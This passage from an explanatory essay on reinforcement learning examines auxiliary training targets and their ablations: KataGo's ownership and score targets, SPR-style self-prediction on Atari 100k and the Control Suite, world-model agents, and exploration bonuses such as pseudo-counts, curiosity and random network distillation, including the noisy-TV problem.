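The 361 ownership labels are correlated, since stones in a connected group live or die together. If a position has ten groups whose fate is undecided, the labels provide closer to ten independent results than 361. They show where on the board the prediction was wrong, but not which move lost a corner. The network still relies on the search for information about individual moves.

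Ownership labels add the most information beyond win-or-loss labels when a player always loses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained new networks from random weights to beat KataGo. Such a network loses almost every game at first, so the win-or-loss label hardly varies and gives it little to learn from. The researchers credit KataGo's auxiliary losses with letting the network learn something useful even from lost games. The ownership map, for example, differs between a heavy defeat and a narrow one.

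### What each component contributed

Wu tested each component by leaving it out of a shorter training run of about two days, then rated the resulting networks by playing them against one another. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 190 points means winning about 75 percent of games. The table compares the runs after each had used self-play computation equivalent to 2.5 billion evaluations of a full-size network. The last column shows the time each reduced run took to reach its rating, divided by the time the main run took to reach the same rating.

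| Component removed | Elo | Below main run | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 1329 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 190 | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 176 | 1.60 |
| Game-specific features and optimisations | 1168 | 161 | 1.55 |
| Playout cap randomisation | 1242 | 87 | 1.37 |
| Opponent-move target | 1255 | 74 | 1.30 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1276 | 53 | 1.25 |

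Global pooling changes the network's structure so that a single layer can combine information from the whole board. The game-specific features add facts about the position to the input, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones and whether a standard capturing tactic works. The run without these features also left out two small optimisations for ending games. The ownership and score targets helped about as much as global pooling or the game-specific features, though the gaps of 14 and 29 points are too small to rank the three firmly.

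Like UNREAL's, these results count against both the sweeping claim and the simple capacity version, since a network with hundreds of additional outputs learned its main task faster. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu recalls that people took AlphaZero's success without such additions to mean that adding nothing might be best. By his account, DeepMind had deliberately left out game-specific improvements to show how far a plain system could go, and many easy gains remained.

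But the added targets explain only part of KataGo's efficiency. The program surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. If the speed-up factors multiply, the two groups of targets give a speed-up of a little over two, and all six factors give about 9.1. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were becoming more effective as the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

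The factors are also approximate because the comparisons cover only the early part of the 19-day main run. The ratings are based on about 147,000 games, so they are fairly precise for these particular networks, but Wu doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs with different random seeds. Wu also removed the ownership and score targets together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

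The score target also affects play directly, because KataGo's search uses the predicted score to give some weight to winning by more points. It is unclear how the run without score targets handled this part of the search, so some of the 190-point gap may have come from the search rather than from better features. This ambiguity doesn't apply to the ownership and opponent-reply targets, because the search doesn't use those predictions to choose moves.

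The table measures sample efficiency. The ratings were still rising when the short runs stopped, so they don't show whether a network without the targets would eventually catch up. The ownership and score targets still helped at the end of those runs, when the networks played at roughly the level of human professionals, and the opponent-move target had little effect early on but more later. This is some evidence against the bitter-lesson version, in which the benefits would fade, though only over two days of training.

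### Predicting the parts of a result

Wu draws a general heuristic from the ownership result. Predicting separate sub-events is "likely to help" when the desired target is their sum, depends on all or any of them happening, or is strongly correlated with them. This is because, as in the corner example, an error in predicting a sub-event gives the network sharper and more local feedback than an error in predicting the whole.

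Wu adds that the heuristic may not always apply and that others have probably found it before. He also notes that there is little theory about when extra targets help. Go is an unusually favourable case, since the rules define the result as a sum over points and every term is visible on the finished board. In many tasks, nobody can write the outcome as a sum or observe its parts.

The heuristic fits the failure of image reconstruction in the UNREAL experiments. The texture of a wall is not part of the score, so predicting it gives no feedback on why the agent scored badly. But pixel control helped, even though changes in the picture are not part of the score either. Predicting the opponent's next move is another exception, since that move is not part of the result. Being part of the result may be a good reason to expect a target to help, but it can't be a requirement.

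A network may also learn to represent such quantities without being trained to predict them. In a reply to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a commenter describes finding a feature in a smaller Go network that a Go player would recognise as predicted ownership or territory. If Go networks tend to develop this feature anyway, the ownership target may mostly make them develop it sooner, which would explain faster learning better than a lasting gain in strength.

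More informative labels can produce larger gains. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) added a loss that trains the policy head towards the moves of a perfect solver. They tested it on Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take bites out of a rectangular grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The agents with and without this loss used the same search budget, and each played 60 full games against itself, spread over three random seeds. The table gives the share of moves that matched the solver's, counting only those for which the solver had a label.

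| Game | Plain AlphaZero | With solver labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% |

On the larger Chomp board, the agent trained with solver labels made no mistakes in any game, while the plain agent never played a perfect game. Neither agent played a perfect game of Connect Four. These scores measure play at the end of training, so they go beyond Wu's evidence, which is about training speed. But the solver supplies correct moves that self-play had failed to find, while ownership labels only make fuller use of games the agent has already played. The test also measures agreement with the solver, which is what the extra loss trains. No such solver exists for full-size Go.

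### When policy and value compete for data

Wu's paper also contains evidence that training targets can conflict, in this case those of AlphaZero's two main heads. With a fixed amount of computation, the value head learns best from many games, even if their quality is slightly lower, because each game yields one result. But the policy head needs long searches, because a short search rarely departs far from the head's own prediction and so teaches it little.

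KataGo eases the conflict with playout cap randomisation. At first, a random quarter of turns received a full search of 600 playouts and the rest a fast search of 100. Only the full searches became training examples for the network. The average cost per turn was

0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts

With the same computation, the program could therefore play about 2.7 times as many games as with 600 playouts on every turn. However, each policy example now required 900 playouts instead of 600, so the program produced a third fewer of them. In Wu's comparison, this arrangement clearly beat fixed searches of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts.

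The run with 600 playouts had so few game results to learn from that it overfitted badly in an informal test, learning the particular games it had seen instead of general patterns. Wu doubled the pool of recent games used for training but still suspected that some early overfitting remained.

This conflict offers little support for the idea that the two heads compete for network capacity. They competed for self-play computation, and a larger network would not have produced more games. Ownership and score targets should ease the shortage of games because they provide more information from each finished game.

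Some targets may make training less efficient. In a 2019 forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu estimated, before trying it, that one proposed score target would lose "several percent of selfplay efficiency". Users wanted the feature because it would make the displayed score easier to interpret.

### Targets in later KataGo networks

Later versions of KataGo added more targets. From 2020 the network also predicted how the search would judge the game in the near future. If v(t + k) is the search's estimate k turns after turn t, the target is

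(1 − λ) Σ λᵏ v(t + k)

where k runs from 0 to the end of the game. Three values of λ give horizons of roughly 6, 16 and 50 turns. A forecast over six turns is less noisy than the final result because fewer later mistakes can affect it, but it inherits any errors in the search's judgement. KataGo's documentation reports slightly faster training and slightly better prediction of the final result. The evidence is thin: a partial test in late 2022 compared two ways of weighting the targets and included no network that learned from the final result alone.

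In 2023, the main networks added a "soft" policy target, a flattened version of the search distribution that contains no new information. Moves with probabilities of 60, 36, 3 and 1 percent might become 30, 26, 14 and 11 percent. Ranking the third and fourth moves correctly does little to reduce the ordinary loss, but it matters more with the flattened target. According to the documentation, the soft target appears to speed up policy learning greatly, but it arrived along with other changes to the network and has no published Elo figure of its own.

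Two other additions come with Elo estimates, but both affect the search directly, so the estimates don't isolate how much the extra training improved the shared features. One addition predicts how wrong the network's short-term forecast is likely to be, and the search gives less weight to uncertain positions. Together with another change to the search, it made the program about 50 Elo stronger than a well-tuned earlier version. The other is an "optimistic" policy head, which learns mainly from turns where the player did better than expected. Using it in the search added about 40 to 90 Elo.

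KataGo's developers have kept score and territory prediction in a far larger training run, which began in November 2020. Volunteers had contributed more than 95 million games by mid-2026, according to KataGo's training site, over twenty times as many as in Wu's original run. Their continued use does not show that the prediction targets still speed up learning at that scale, because players also use the predictions to study their games. High average strength also does not guarantee good play in the worst case. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97 percent of games, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that one of their attacks also works on ELF OpenGo and several other programs.

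## Predicting future states when data is scarce

KataGo can always generate more data by playing itself, but a robot learns in real time, so experience is often its tightest limit. Extra targets then matter most if they help the robot learn more from each step. Every environment provides one such target, which is what happens next. Many agents now learn to predict their own internal features a few steps ahead, which researchers call latent self-prediction because the features are hidden ("latent") inside the network.

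It has been harder than in Go to determine whether the extra target, predicting future states, caused the gains. A much simpler method, training on slightly shifted copies of each image, gave similar gains at about the same time, and several groups have since tried to separate the two effects.

### How SPR predicts its own features

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPR, which adds a single auxiliary loss to Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that combines several improvements to the basic algorithm.

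SPR's encoder has three convolutional layers and turns four stacked screens into an array of 64 × 7 × 7 = 3,136 features, written z. A small network called the transition model, h, takes these features and the agent's action and predicts the features one step later. It then uses its own prediction as the input for the next step:

ẑ₁ = h(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = h(ẑ₁, a₁), … , ẑ₅ = h(ẑ₄, a₄)

The actions are the ones the agent really took, so SPR can check each prediction against the screen that followed. A second network, the target encoder, computes the features of those later screens. Predictions and targets each pass through a further layer, which gives the vectors ŷ and y, and the loss compares their directions:

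L_SPR = −Σ (ŷₖ · yₖ) / (‖ŷₖ‖ ‖yₖ‖)

The sum runs over the five steps. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so perfect predictions give a loss of −5. The full loss is L_RL + λL_SPR, with λ = 2.

A loss like this has a trivial solution. If the encoder gives every screen the same features, the transition model can predict them perfectly, but they contain no information about the game. Researchers call this collapse. SPR guards against it by blocking gradients into the target encoder, so training can move a prediction towards its target but can't make the target easier to predict. Instead, the target encoder's weights follow those of the main encoder:

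θ_target ← τ·θ_target + (1 − τ)·θ

When SPR trains on unaltered images, it sets τ to 0.99, so the target encoder moves 1 percent of the way toward the online encoder at each update. Its best-scoring version trains on randomly shifted images and sets τ to 0, which makes the target encoder an up-to-date copy of the online encoder. This version still blocks the gradient through the target encoder, and its median score fell from 0.415 to 0.278 when the gradient was not blocked.

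The cosine also matters because it ignores the length of the vectors. If the prediction is (0.02, 0) and the target is (0, 0.02), their squared difference is only 0.0008, so a network trained on squared error could reduce its loss by shrinking all its features towards zero. Shrinking them would not reduce a cosine loss, because the cosine is 0 both for this pair and for (20, 0) and (0, 20). When Schwarzer and colleagues replaced the cosine with squared error, the agent played only slightly better than at random.

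Because the targets are features, the encoder can drop details such as background textures. An image-reconstruction loss, like the one Jaderberg and colleagues compared with pixel control, penalizes the encoder for dropping them.

### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from little data is Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets 100,000 steps per game. Each step lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play, about as long as the human reference players had to practise. Atari agents usually train for 50 million steps.

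In 2020, SPR reached a record median human-normalised score of 0.415, where 1 is the human reference. This was 55 percent higher than the previous best of 0.268. SPR also beat the human reference on seven games. Later agents have scored far higher.

The median of 26 games is the average of the two middle scores, which here were Frostbite's 0.411 and Pong's 0.419. Battle Zone was just below at 0.410, but the next game down, Demon Attack, scored only 0.216. If Frostbite and Battle Zone had both scored below Demon Attack, the median would have been about 0.32, with the other 24 scores unchanged. Schwarzer and colleagues called the median unreliable, and they averaged ten random seeds when most earlier work had used five or fewer.

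In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues reran several Atari 100k agents 100 times per game. SPR's median score was about 0.40, slightly lower than first reported but still the highest among the agents they compared. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The interquartile mean depends on many more games than the median does, and is less affected by a few extreme scores than the ordinary mean is.

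### Image augmentation as a rival explanation

SPR's headline gain does not show how much the prediction loss contributed, because SPR also used image augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. The same problem had already come up with CURL, an agent that Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel introduced in 2020. CURL takes two random crops of the same screen and trains the encoder to match them to each other rather than to crops of other screens:

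L = −log [exp(q · k₊) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ)]

Here q is the feature vector of one crop, k₊ is that of its partner, and the sum runs over all the candidates in the batch. CURL credited this contrastive loss with the agent's gains. In continuous-control tasks, however, the agent also learned its values from cropped images.

Laskin and other colleagues then built RAD, which kept CURL's image augmentation but dropped its contrastive loss. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, RAD's results suggest that most of CURL's benefit came from augmentation. DrQ, by Yarats, Kostrikov and Fergus, also has no auxiliary loss. It shifts each image in two random ways and averages the two Q-values. On Atari 100k, DrQ had a higher median score than CURL (0.268 against 0.175) but a slightly lower mean (0.357 against 0.381).

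Augmentation probably helps for much the same reason as Caruana's data amplification. A network trained on only two hours of play can memorise it, and shifted copies give it more to learn from. But augmentation is also a form of specification, because training the network to give a picture and its shifted copy the same value teaches it that a shift of a few pixels doesn't matter, which a person had to know. The dispute is therefore about which extra information helps and how best to supply it. Even if augmentation explained all of SPR's gain, this would not support the claim that specifying more reduces capability.

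Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, ran the broadest test. They tried 19 self-supervised losses and hand-made combinations on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and machines for an agent to control. Self-supervised losses take their targets from the data, without human labels. Each agent trained for 100,000 environment steps, and the training was repeated with ten random seeds.

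An evolutionary search set the weights of six losses and the size of the image crops. Several agents trained with each candidate set of weights, and the search moved towards the sets whose agents scored well. One version of the search used a single task, and another used all six tasks.

The table shows some of the results. The relative score is the number of standard deviations a method lies above or below the average method, summed over the six tasks.

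| Method | Relative score |
|---|---|
| DrQ, augmentation only | 6.0 |
| Evolved combination, searched on six tasks | 5.5 |
| RAD, augmentation only | 5.3 |
| Matching two crops of the same image (DINO) | 4.0 |
| Predicting the reward | 3.8 |
| CURL | 1.1 |
| Random crops from 100 × 100 pixels, no extra loss | 1.0 |
| Predicting the next features, one step | −6.2 |
| No augmentation, no extra loss | −8.9 |

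Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised losses do not meaningfully improve on well-designed augmentation. No single loss matched RAD or DrQ, and even the best evolved combination only slightly outperformed RAD.

However, the methods in the table differ in augmentation as well as in loss. The single losses all used random crops from 100 × 100 pixels, whereas RAD and DrQ mostly used other kinds of augmentation. The fair baseline for a single loss is the agent with the same crops and no extra loss, which scored 1.0. Eight of the 19 methods beat it, some by a wide margin. The evolved combination used smaller crops, from 88 and 89 pixels, and a plain agent with crops from 88 pixels scored only 0.2. This suggests that some losses improved on a given kind of augmentation, but that choosing better augmentation was an easier way to get the same gain.

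Several losses severely hurt performance. The agent trained with one-step feature prediction scored 0.7 points on a running task, while the agent with the same crops and no extra loss scored 172. The first agent did slightly better than the second at spinning an object with a finger. One-step feature prediction is the closest loss in the study to SPR's, but it uses squared error and looks only one step ahead, and both choices had hurt performance in SPR's own tests. Li and colleagues did not test SPR's five-step cosine loss.

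Poor weighting of the prediction errors also hurt performance. One loss combined the errors for the next features and the reward by averaging over every number in the output. Because the reward is a single number among many features, its error barely affected the average. Giving the two parts equal weight raised the score on the running task from 12 to 216.

CURL's advantage in the study shrank with more data. After 100,000 steps, CURL outscored the plain agent with the same crops on three of the six tasks, but after 200,000 steps it led on only one. On the running task, it went from leading 215 to 172 to trailing 308 to 424. This fits the bitter-lesson version of the claim, though doubling the data once is a limited test.

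Like the auxiliary losses, augmentation helped in some settings but not others. In seven Atari games, with 20 seeds per game, Li and colleagues found that the augmentation they used made Rainbow worse overall. Image reconstruction, which had lowered A3C's final scores in the Labyrinth mazes, worked best in these games. On a real robot arm that had to reach for a cube, agents learned nothing useful without augmentation, and augmentation alone beat both CURL and an evolved combination of losses.

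### What SPR's own tests show

Schwarzer and colleagues had tested the prediction loss and augmentation separately, using the same base agent, settings and seeds:

| | Mean, no augmentation | Mean, with augmentation | Median, no augmentation | Median, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow alone | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.204 | 0.346 |
| Rainbow with the SPR loss | 0.463 | 0.704 | 0.307 | 0.415 |

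Augmentation and the prediction loss each roughly doubled the mean score alone, and together they nearly tripled it. The loss therefore helps beyond what augmentation provides. But it raised the augmented agent's median score by 20 percent, much less than the headline gain of 55 percent over DrQ. The rest of that gain came from a stronger base agent.

Further ablations show that the number of steps predicted mattered. With augmentation in every case, the median was 0.415 for predicting five steps, 0.301 for predicting one step, and 0.271 for matching two altered views of the same moment without prediction. The last two had lower medians than the agent with no extra loss, though slightly higher means. Four contrastive losses in the same agent also had lower medians than the agent with no extra loss, between 0.172 and 0.231. The critics of CURL thus seem to have been right about its kind of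 loss, but their argument doesn't apply to predicting several steps ahead.

SPR also needed the prediction loss to train a large part of the network. The encoder contains only about 80,000 of the network's three to four million weights. SPR normally passes the encoder's features through the first layer of the Q-learning head before comparing them, so the loss trains that layer too. When Schwarzer and colleagues compared the encoder's features directly, the median score fell to 0.171, half that of the agent with no extra loss. They suggest that the loss then affects too little of the network, and that the encoder's three layers may struggle to produce features that are both rich and unaffected by augmentation.

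The two agents had the same amount of data, but the one with the SPR loss used more compute. With augmentation, a run took 4.6 hours with the loss and 2.1 hours without it. The extra compute is often worthwhile when experience is scarce, but the comparison does not show how the agent without the loss would have performed with twice the compute.

### Prediction inside learned world models

Later agents made prediction more central by learning a world model, a network that simulates the environment well enough for the agent to plan or practise in it. MuZero, for example, runs a tree search like AlphaZero's inside a learned model. It trains the model to predict rewards, values and good moves, without comparing the model's predicted features with those of the next screen.

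EfficientZero (Ye et al., 2021) added a consistency loss much like SPR's to MuZero. In ablations on Atari 100k, removing this loss cut the mean score by more than half, a larger drop than removing either of the agent's other two main additions caused. But the agent's search relies on the predicted features, so the loss improved its planning as well as the features it learned from.

DreamerV3 learns its policy from sequences that its world model generates. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested which training signals shape the model's features by blocking gradients. In one version, the decoder still learned to reconstruct the image, but its errors could not change the features. In another, they blocked the gradients from predicting rewards and values. Blocking the reconstruction gradients hurt performance far more. DreamerV3's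 features therefore depended more on image reconstruction, which needs no labels or information about the task, than on reward and value prediction.

*Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) argues that predicting only the next state is too easy, because consecutive game screens look so alike that a model can do well by predicting almost no change. The paper's agent, TWISTER, is also trained to identify the correct future state among the others in the batch, up to ten steps ahead, given the actions in between. Without this loss, its mean score on Atari 100k fell from 162 to 112 percent of the human reference, and its median from 77 to 44 percent.

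Those figures come from five seeds on all 26 games. Gopher alone accounts for 39 of the mean's 162 points, because TWISTER scored about ten times the human reference there. But the median also fell sharply.

TWISTER's other ablations suggest when its contrastive loss helps. When the agent had to predict the future without knowing its own actions, the mean and median scores were 111 and 42 percent, no better than without the loss. Burchi and Timofte explain that the future is then mostly unpredictable, which makes the task almost impossible. Predicting 15 steps ahead worked less well than predicting ten. Without image augmentation in the contrastive loss, the mean fell to 120 percent but the median only to 68 percent, so the loss seems to have helped in the typical game even without altered images.

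### Prediction without planning

If prediction mainly improves the features, an agent should benefit from it even without using a world model to plan. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro et al., 2025) tests this idea with an agent called MR.Q. Its encoder learns to predict the reward, the next features and whether the episode ends, over several steps. The value and policy networks use the encoder's features but send no gradients back into it, so the features are learned entirely from prediction.

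Fujimoto and colleagues compared this with a version that dropped the prediction losses and trained the encoder through the value function, as ordinary deep Q-learning does. The table shows how this change and two others affected the average score over five seeds. The Gym scores cover five walking and running tasks and are relative to an older agent, TD3. The Control Suite scores are points out of 1,000, and the Atari scores are human-normalised.

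| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control Suite, body measurements | Control Suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction losses | −0.56 | −190 | −70 | −0.78 |
| No separate target encoder | −0.53 | −350 | −150 | −0.86 |
| Predictions over one step only | +0.07 | −10 | −40 | −0.33 |

Removing the prediction losses lowered the average score on all four benchmarks. In the Control Suite, the drop was larger when the agent received measurements of its body than when it received images. The benefit therefore can't come only from learning to interpret images, where one would expect augmentation to help in a similar way.

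The test in the first row doesn't isolate next-state prediction, because it removes the reward and termination targets too. It also changes which loss trains the encoder, so it is closer to replacing one learning signal with another than to setting an auxiliary weight to zero.

The second row shows how much the design of the loss matters. Without a separate target encoder, the features and their targets can collapse together to a trivial solution, as in SPR. On both versions of the Control Suite, removing this encoder hurt performance about twice as much as removing the prediction losses. A similar change hurt SPR less. SPR's encoder also learns from the Q-learning loss, and Schwarzer and colleagues think this second gradient discourages collapse.

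The best number of steps to predict varies with the task. Predicting only one step ahead lowered MR.Q's performance considerably on Atari but raised it slightly on Gym.

### OG-SPR and the cost of a direct loss

*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests in more detail when self-prediction helps or hurts. Its agent, OG-SPR, predicts the next image, the total reward over the next three steps, and its own features five steps ahead. The agent was tested on 28 Control Suite tasks with image inputs, using 500,000 steps and five seeds.

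Liu and colleagues suspected that forcing the shared features to be predictable might restrict them too much. They therefore added two small linear layers, called adapters. One follows the image encoder and produces the state features, h. A further network combines h with an action to give the state-action features, z, which the value function uses. The second adapter converts z into a prediction of the next h:

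image → encoder → adapter 1 → h

h and action → state-action encoder → z → adapter 2 → predicted next h

The value function can use any useful part of z, while adapter 2 extracts the part needed for prediction. Without adapters, the self-prediction loss acts directly on the shared features.

In the results below, raw scores range from 0 to 1,000 on each task. The normalised score is the agent's improvement over random play divided by the improvement of DrQ-v2, the successor to DrQ, so DrQ-v2 scores 1.

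| Version | Raw mean | Raw interquartile mean | Normalised mean | Normalised interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete OG-SPR | 626 | 730 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
| No self-prediction | 608 | 704 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| Direct self-prediction, no adapters | 597 | 676 | 3.73 | 1.39 |
| No next-image prediction | 615 | 712 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
| No short-term reward prediction | 613 | 706 | 4.60 | 1.59 |

Self-prediction with adapters beat no self-prediction on every measure. The agent without self-prediction still had the other two auxiliary losses, so the comparison shows what self-prediction adds to them. The direct loss did worse than no self-prediction on raw scores (597 against 608) but clearly better on normalised scores (3.73 against 2.62).

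The disagreement comes from the tasks on which DrQ-v2 barely scores:

| Task | DrQ-v2 | No self-prediction | Direct loss | Complete OG-SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, walking | 750 | 795 | 561 | 837 |
| Finger, hard turning task | 223 | 920 | 747 | 928 |
| Cheetah, running | 728 | 854 | 726 | 780 |
| Dog, standing | 43 | 240 | 401 | 357 |
| Dog, running | 10 | 62 | 78 | 90 |
| Humanoid, walking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

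Compared with no self-prediction, the direct loss cost 234 points in four-legged walking and gained 161 points in dog standing. In the raw mean, the loss outweighs the gain. For the normalised mean, each difference has to be divided by DrQ-v2's score on that task. Ignoring the small correction for random play,

−234 / 750 ≈ −0.3 and +161 / 43 ≈ +3.7

so the gain counts about twelve times as much as the loss. Over all 28 tasks, the direct loss lowered the total raw score by about 300 points, mostly because of the first three tasks in the table. It raised scores on all four dog tasks, and these dominate the normalised mean.

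Neither measure is wrong, since the direct loss helped with a complicated body that the agent had hardly begun to control and hurt on several tasks that the agent already did well without it. But the normalised mean can exaggerate tiny differences. The complete agent's 15 points for humanoid walking count as several times DrQ-v2's score, but an agent with 15 points out of 1,000 can't walk. Such small leads may still be early signs of progress, since OG-SPR reached 316 points on this task after 2 million steps, against 48 for MR.Q. Liu and colleagues report scores for the ablated versions only at 500,000 steps, so it is unclear how much of this later lead came from self-prediction.

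The raw scores are among the better evidence that an added signal can harmfully restrict a network's features, as Liu and colleagues suspected. But they solved the problem by changing where the loss acts while keeping the target. A lack of capacity is also unlikely to explain the problem, because two linear layers add very little to the network.

Tuning could explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues chose a self-prediction weight of 5 after tests on two tasks, then used it everywhere. A smaller weight might have suited the direct loss better. With five seeds, some results are also very uncertain. For example, the 95 percent interval for the direct loss in four-legged walking runs from 436 to 753.

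Features that described the body better did not always produce better behaviour. Liu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a linear predictor to recover the body's positions and movements from the state features. In cheetah running, the error was 0.035 for the complete agent and 3.7 for the agent without self-prediction, yet the latter scored higher, with 854 points against 780. The value function can be nonlinear, so the agent may still be able to use information that is hard for the linear predictor to recover.

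### Weaker results on Atari

OG-SPR did not have the same advantage on Atari 100k. Its mean human-normalised score was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for MR.Q and 0.93 for an agent that predicts images but not its own features. The original SPR had the lowest mean, 0.66, but its interquartile mean of 0.43 was slightly above OG-SPR's 0.42.

These comparisons are between whole agents, so they don't isolate the effect of the self-prediction loss. Scores on individual games also vary a great deal between experiments. In the driving game Up N Down, SPR scored about 28,100 points in its original paper and 7,300 in the newer comparison. That change alone would lower SPR's mean human-normalized score over the 26 games by 0.07.

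Liu and colleagues suggest that OG-SPR needs more adaptation for games with a fixed set of joystick actions. They built it for continuous movements and made only minimal changes for Atari. They also used the same auxiliary loss weights for every game, although the best balance may differ between games.

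## Exploration bonuses in Atari games

Auxiliary losses do little for an agent that never reaches a reward, as UNREAL's failure at Capture the Flag showed. Exploration bonuses address this by giving the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. They raised scores greatly in a few games, most famously Montezuma's Revenge, but in many others they made little difference or lowered the score.

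### Why random exploration fails in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps, with 24 rooms on the first level. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the player has to do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb one more ladder to reach a key.

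Many deep Q-learning agents explore with ε-greedy, a rule under which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Until the agent finds a reward, its value estimates give it no information about where to go, so it wanders more or less at random. DQN, an early agent of this kind, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

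Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The odds of passing successive obstacles multiply, so if random play gets past each of three obstacles once in a thousand attempts, it gets past all three in a row once in a billion. Burda and colleagues add that more recent agents reliably reach about 2,500 points without special exploration methods, so an exploration bonus has to beat that score rather than zero.

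### Counts and prediction errors as rewards

In a small environment, an agent can count its visits to each state, N(s), and receive a bonus of 1/√N(s). The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. But in Atari games the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count would be zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with pseudo-counts. Their agent trains a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were a simple counter that had recorded this screen N times out of n, then

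ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If training on a screen raises its probability from 2 to 3 percent, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 2.01 percent, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model had little left to learn about that screen. A new screen that resembles familiar ones also gets a fairly high count. The weighted bonus was

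βb = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.004 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 196.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used prediction error instead:

b = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the features of the next screen, φ̂(s′) is the network's prediction of them from the current features and the action, and η is a scaling factor. SPR also predicts its own features, but it uses the error only as a loss to reduce. Pathak and colleagues train the predictor to reduce the error and also reward the policy for reaching screens where the error is high. As the predictions for a place improve, the bonus there shrinks and the agent moves on.

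Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, predicts nothing about the future. It uses a network f whose random weights never change, and trains a second network f̂ to reproduce f's output on the screens that the agent visits:

b = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is low on screens like those f̂ has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, which makes it useful even though the output of f has no meaning in itself.

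### How a bonus changes the agent's goal

Unlike an auxiliary loss, an exploration bonus changes the reward the policy learns to maximise, from r to r + βb. The best policy for this sum may not be the best one for the game.

The possible cost has a simple limit. Let J(π) be the expected return from the game's reward and B(π) the expected return from the bonus. Let π₀ be the best policy for the game alone and π_β the best policy for the sum. Since π_β is the best for the sum,

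J(π_β) + βB(π_β) ≥ J(π₀) + βB(π₀)

and therefore

J(π₀) − J(π_β) ≤ β[B(π_β) − B(π₀)]

The agent can lose at most β times the extra bonus it collects. If the bonus fades as the environment becomes familiar, so does the possible loss. A bonus that never fades can distract the agent permanently. (Some kinds of reward shaping leave the best policy unchanged by design, but ordinary novelty bonuses offer no such guarantee.)

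Like the subset argument for constraints, this inequality compares the best possible policies. In practice, an agent without a bonus may never find π₀, so a bonus can raise the agent's score even if it lowers the score of the best possible policy.

### The noisy TV problem

An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can keep watching a television showing white noise forever, because no amount of training will make the next image predictable. This is the best-known example of a bonus that never fades, and Pathak and colleagues attribute it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

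A coin that the agent can flip at every step has the same effect. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. With γ = 0.99, flipping the coin forever gives a discounted bonus of

0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25

Suppose the only alternative is to walk a hundred steps to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. After discounting, that reward is worth about 0.37 now, so the coin is more attractive whenever β is above roughly 0.015.

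Pathak and colleagues tried to remove such noise from the features by training them to identify which action the agent took between two screens. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with this task, so the network isn't trained to represent them. But noise is still a problem if the agent's own actions produce it, for instance with a remote control. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a 3D maze with a television and showed that an agent could reward itself this way without making progress.

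The noisy-TV problem also appeared in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a fixed series of moves, the test sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. Burda and colleagues found that an agent given a bonus for next-state prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

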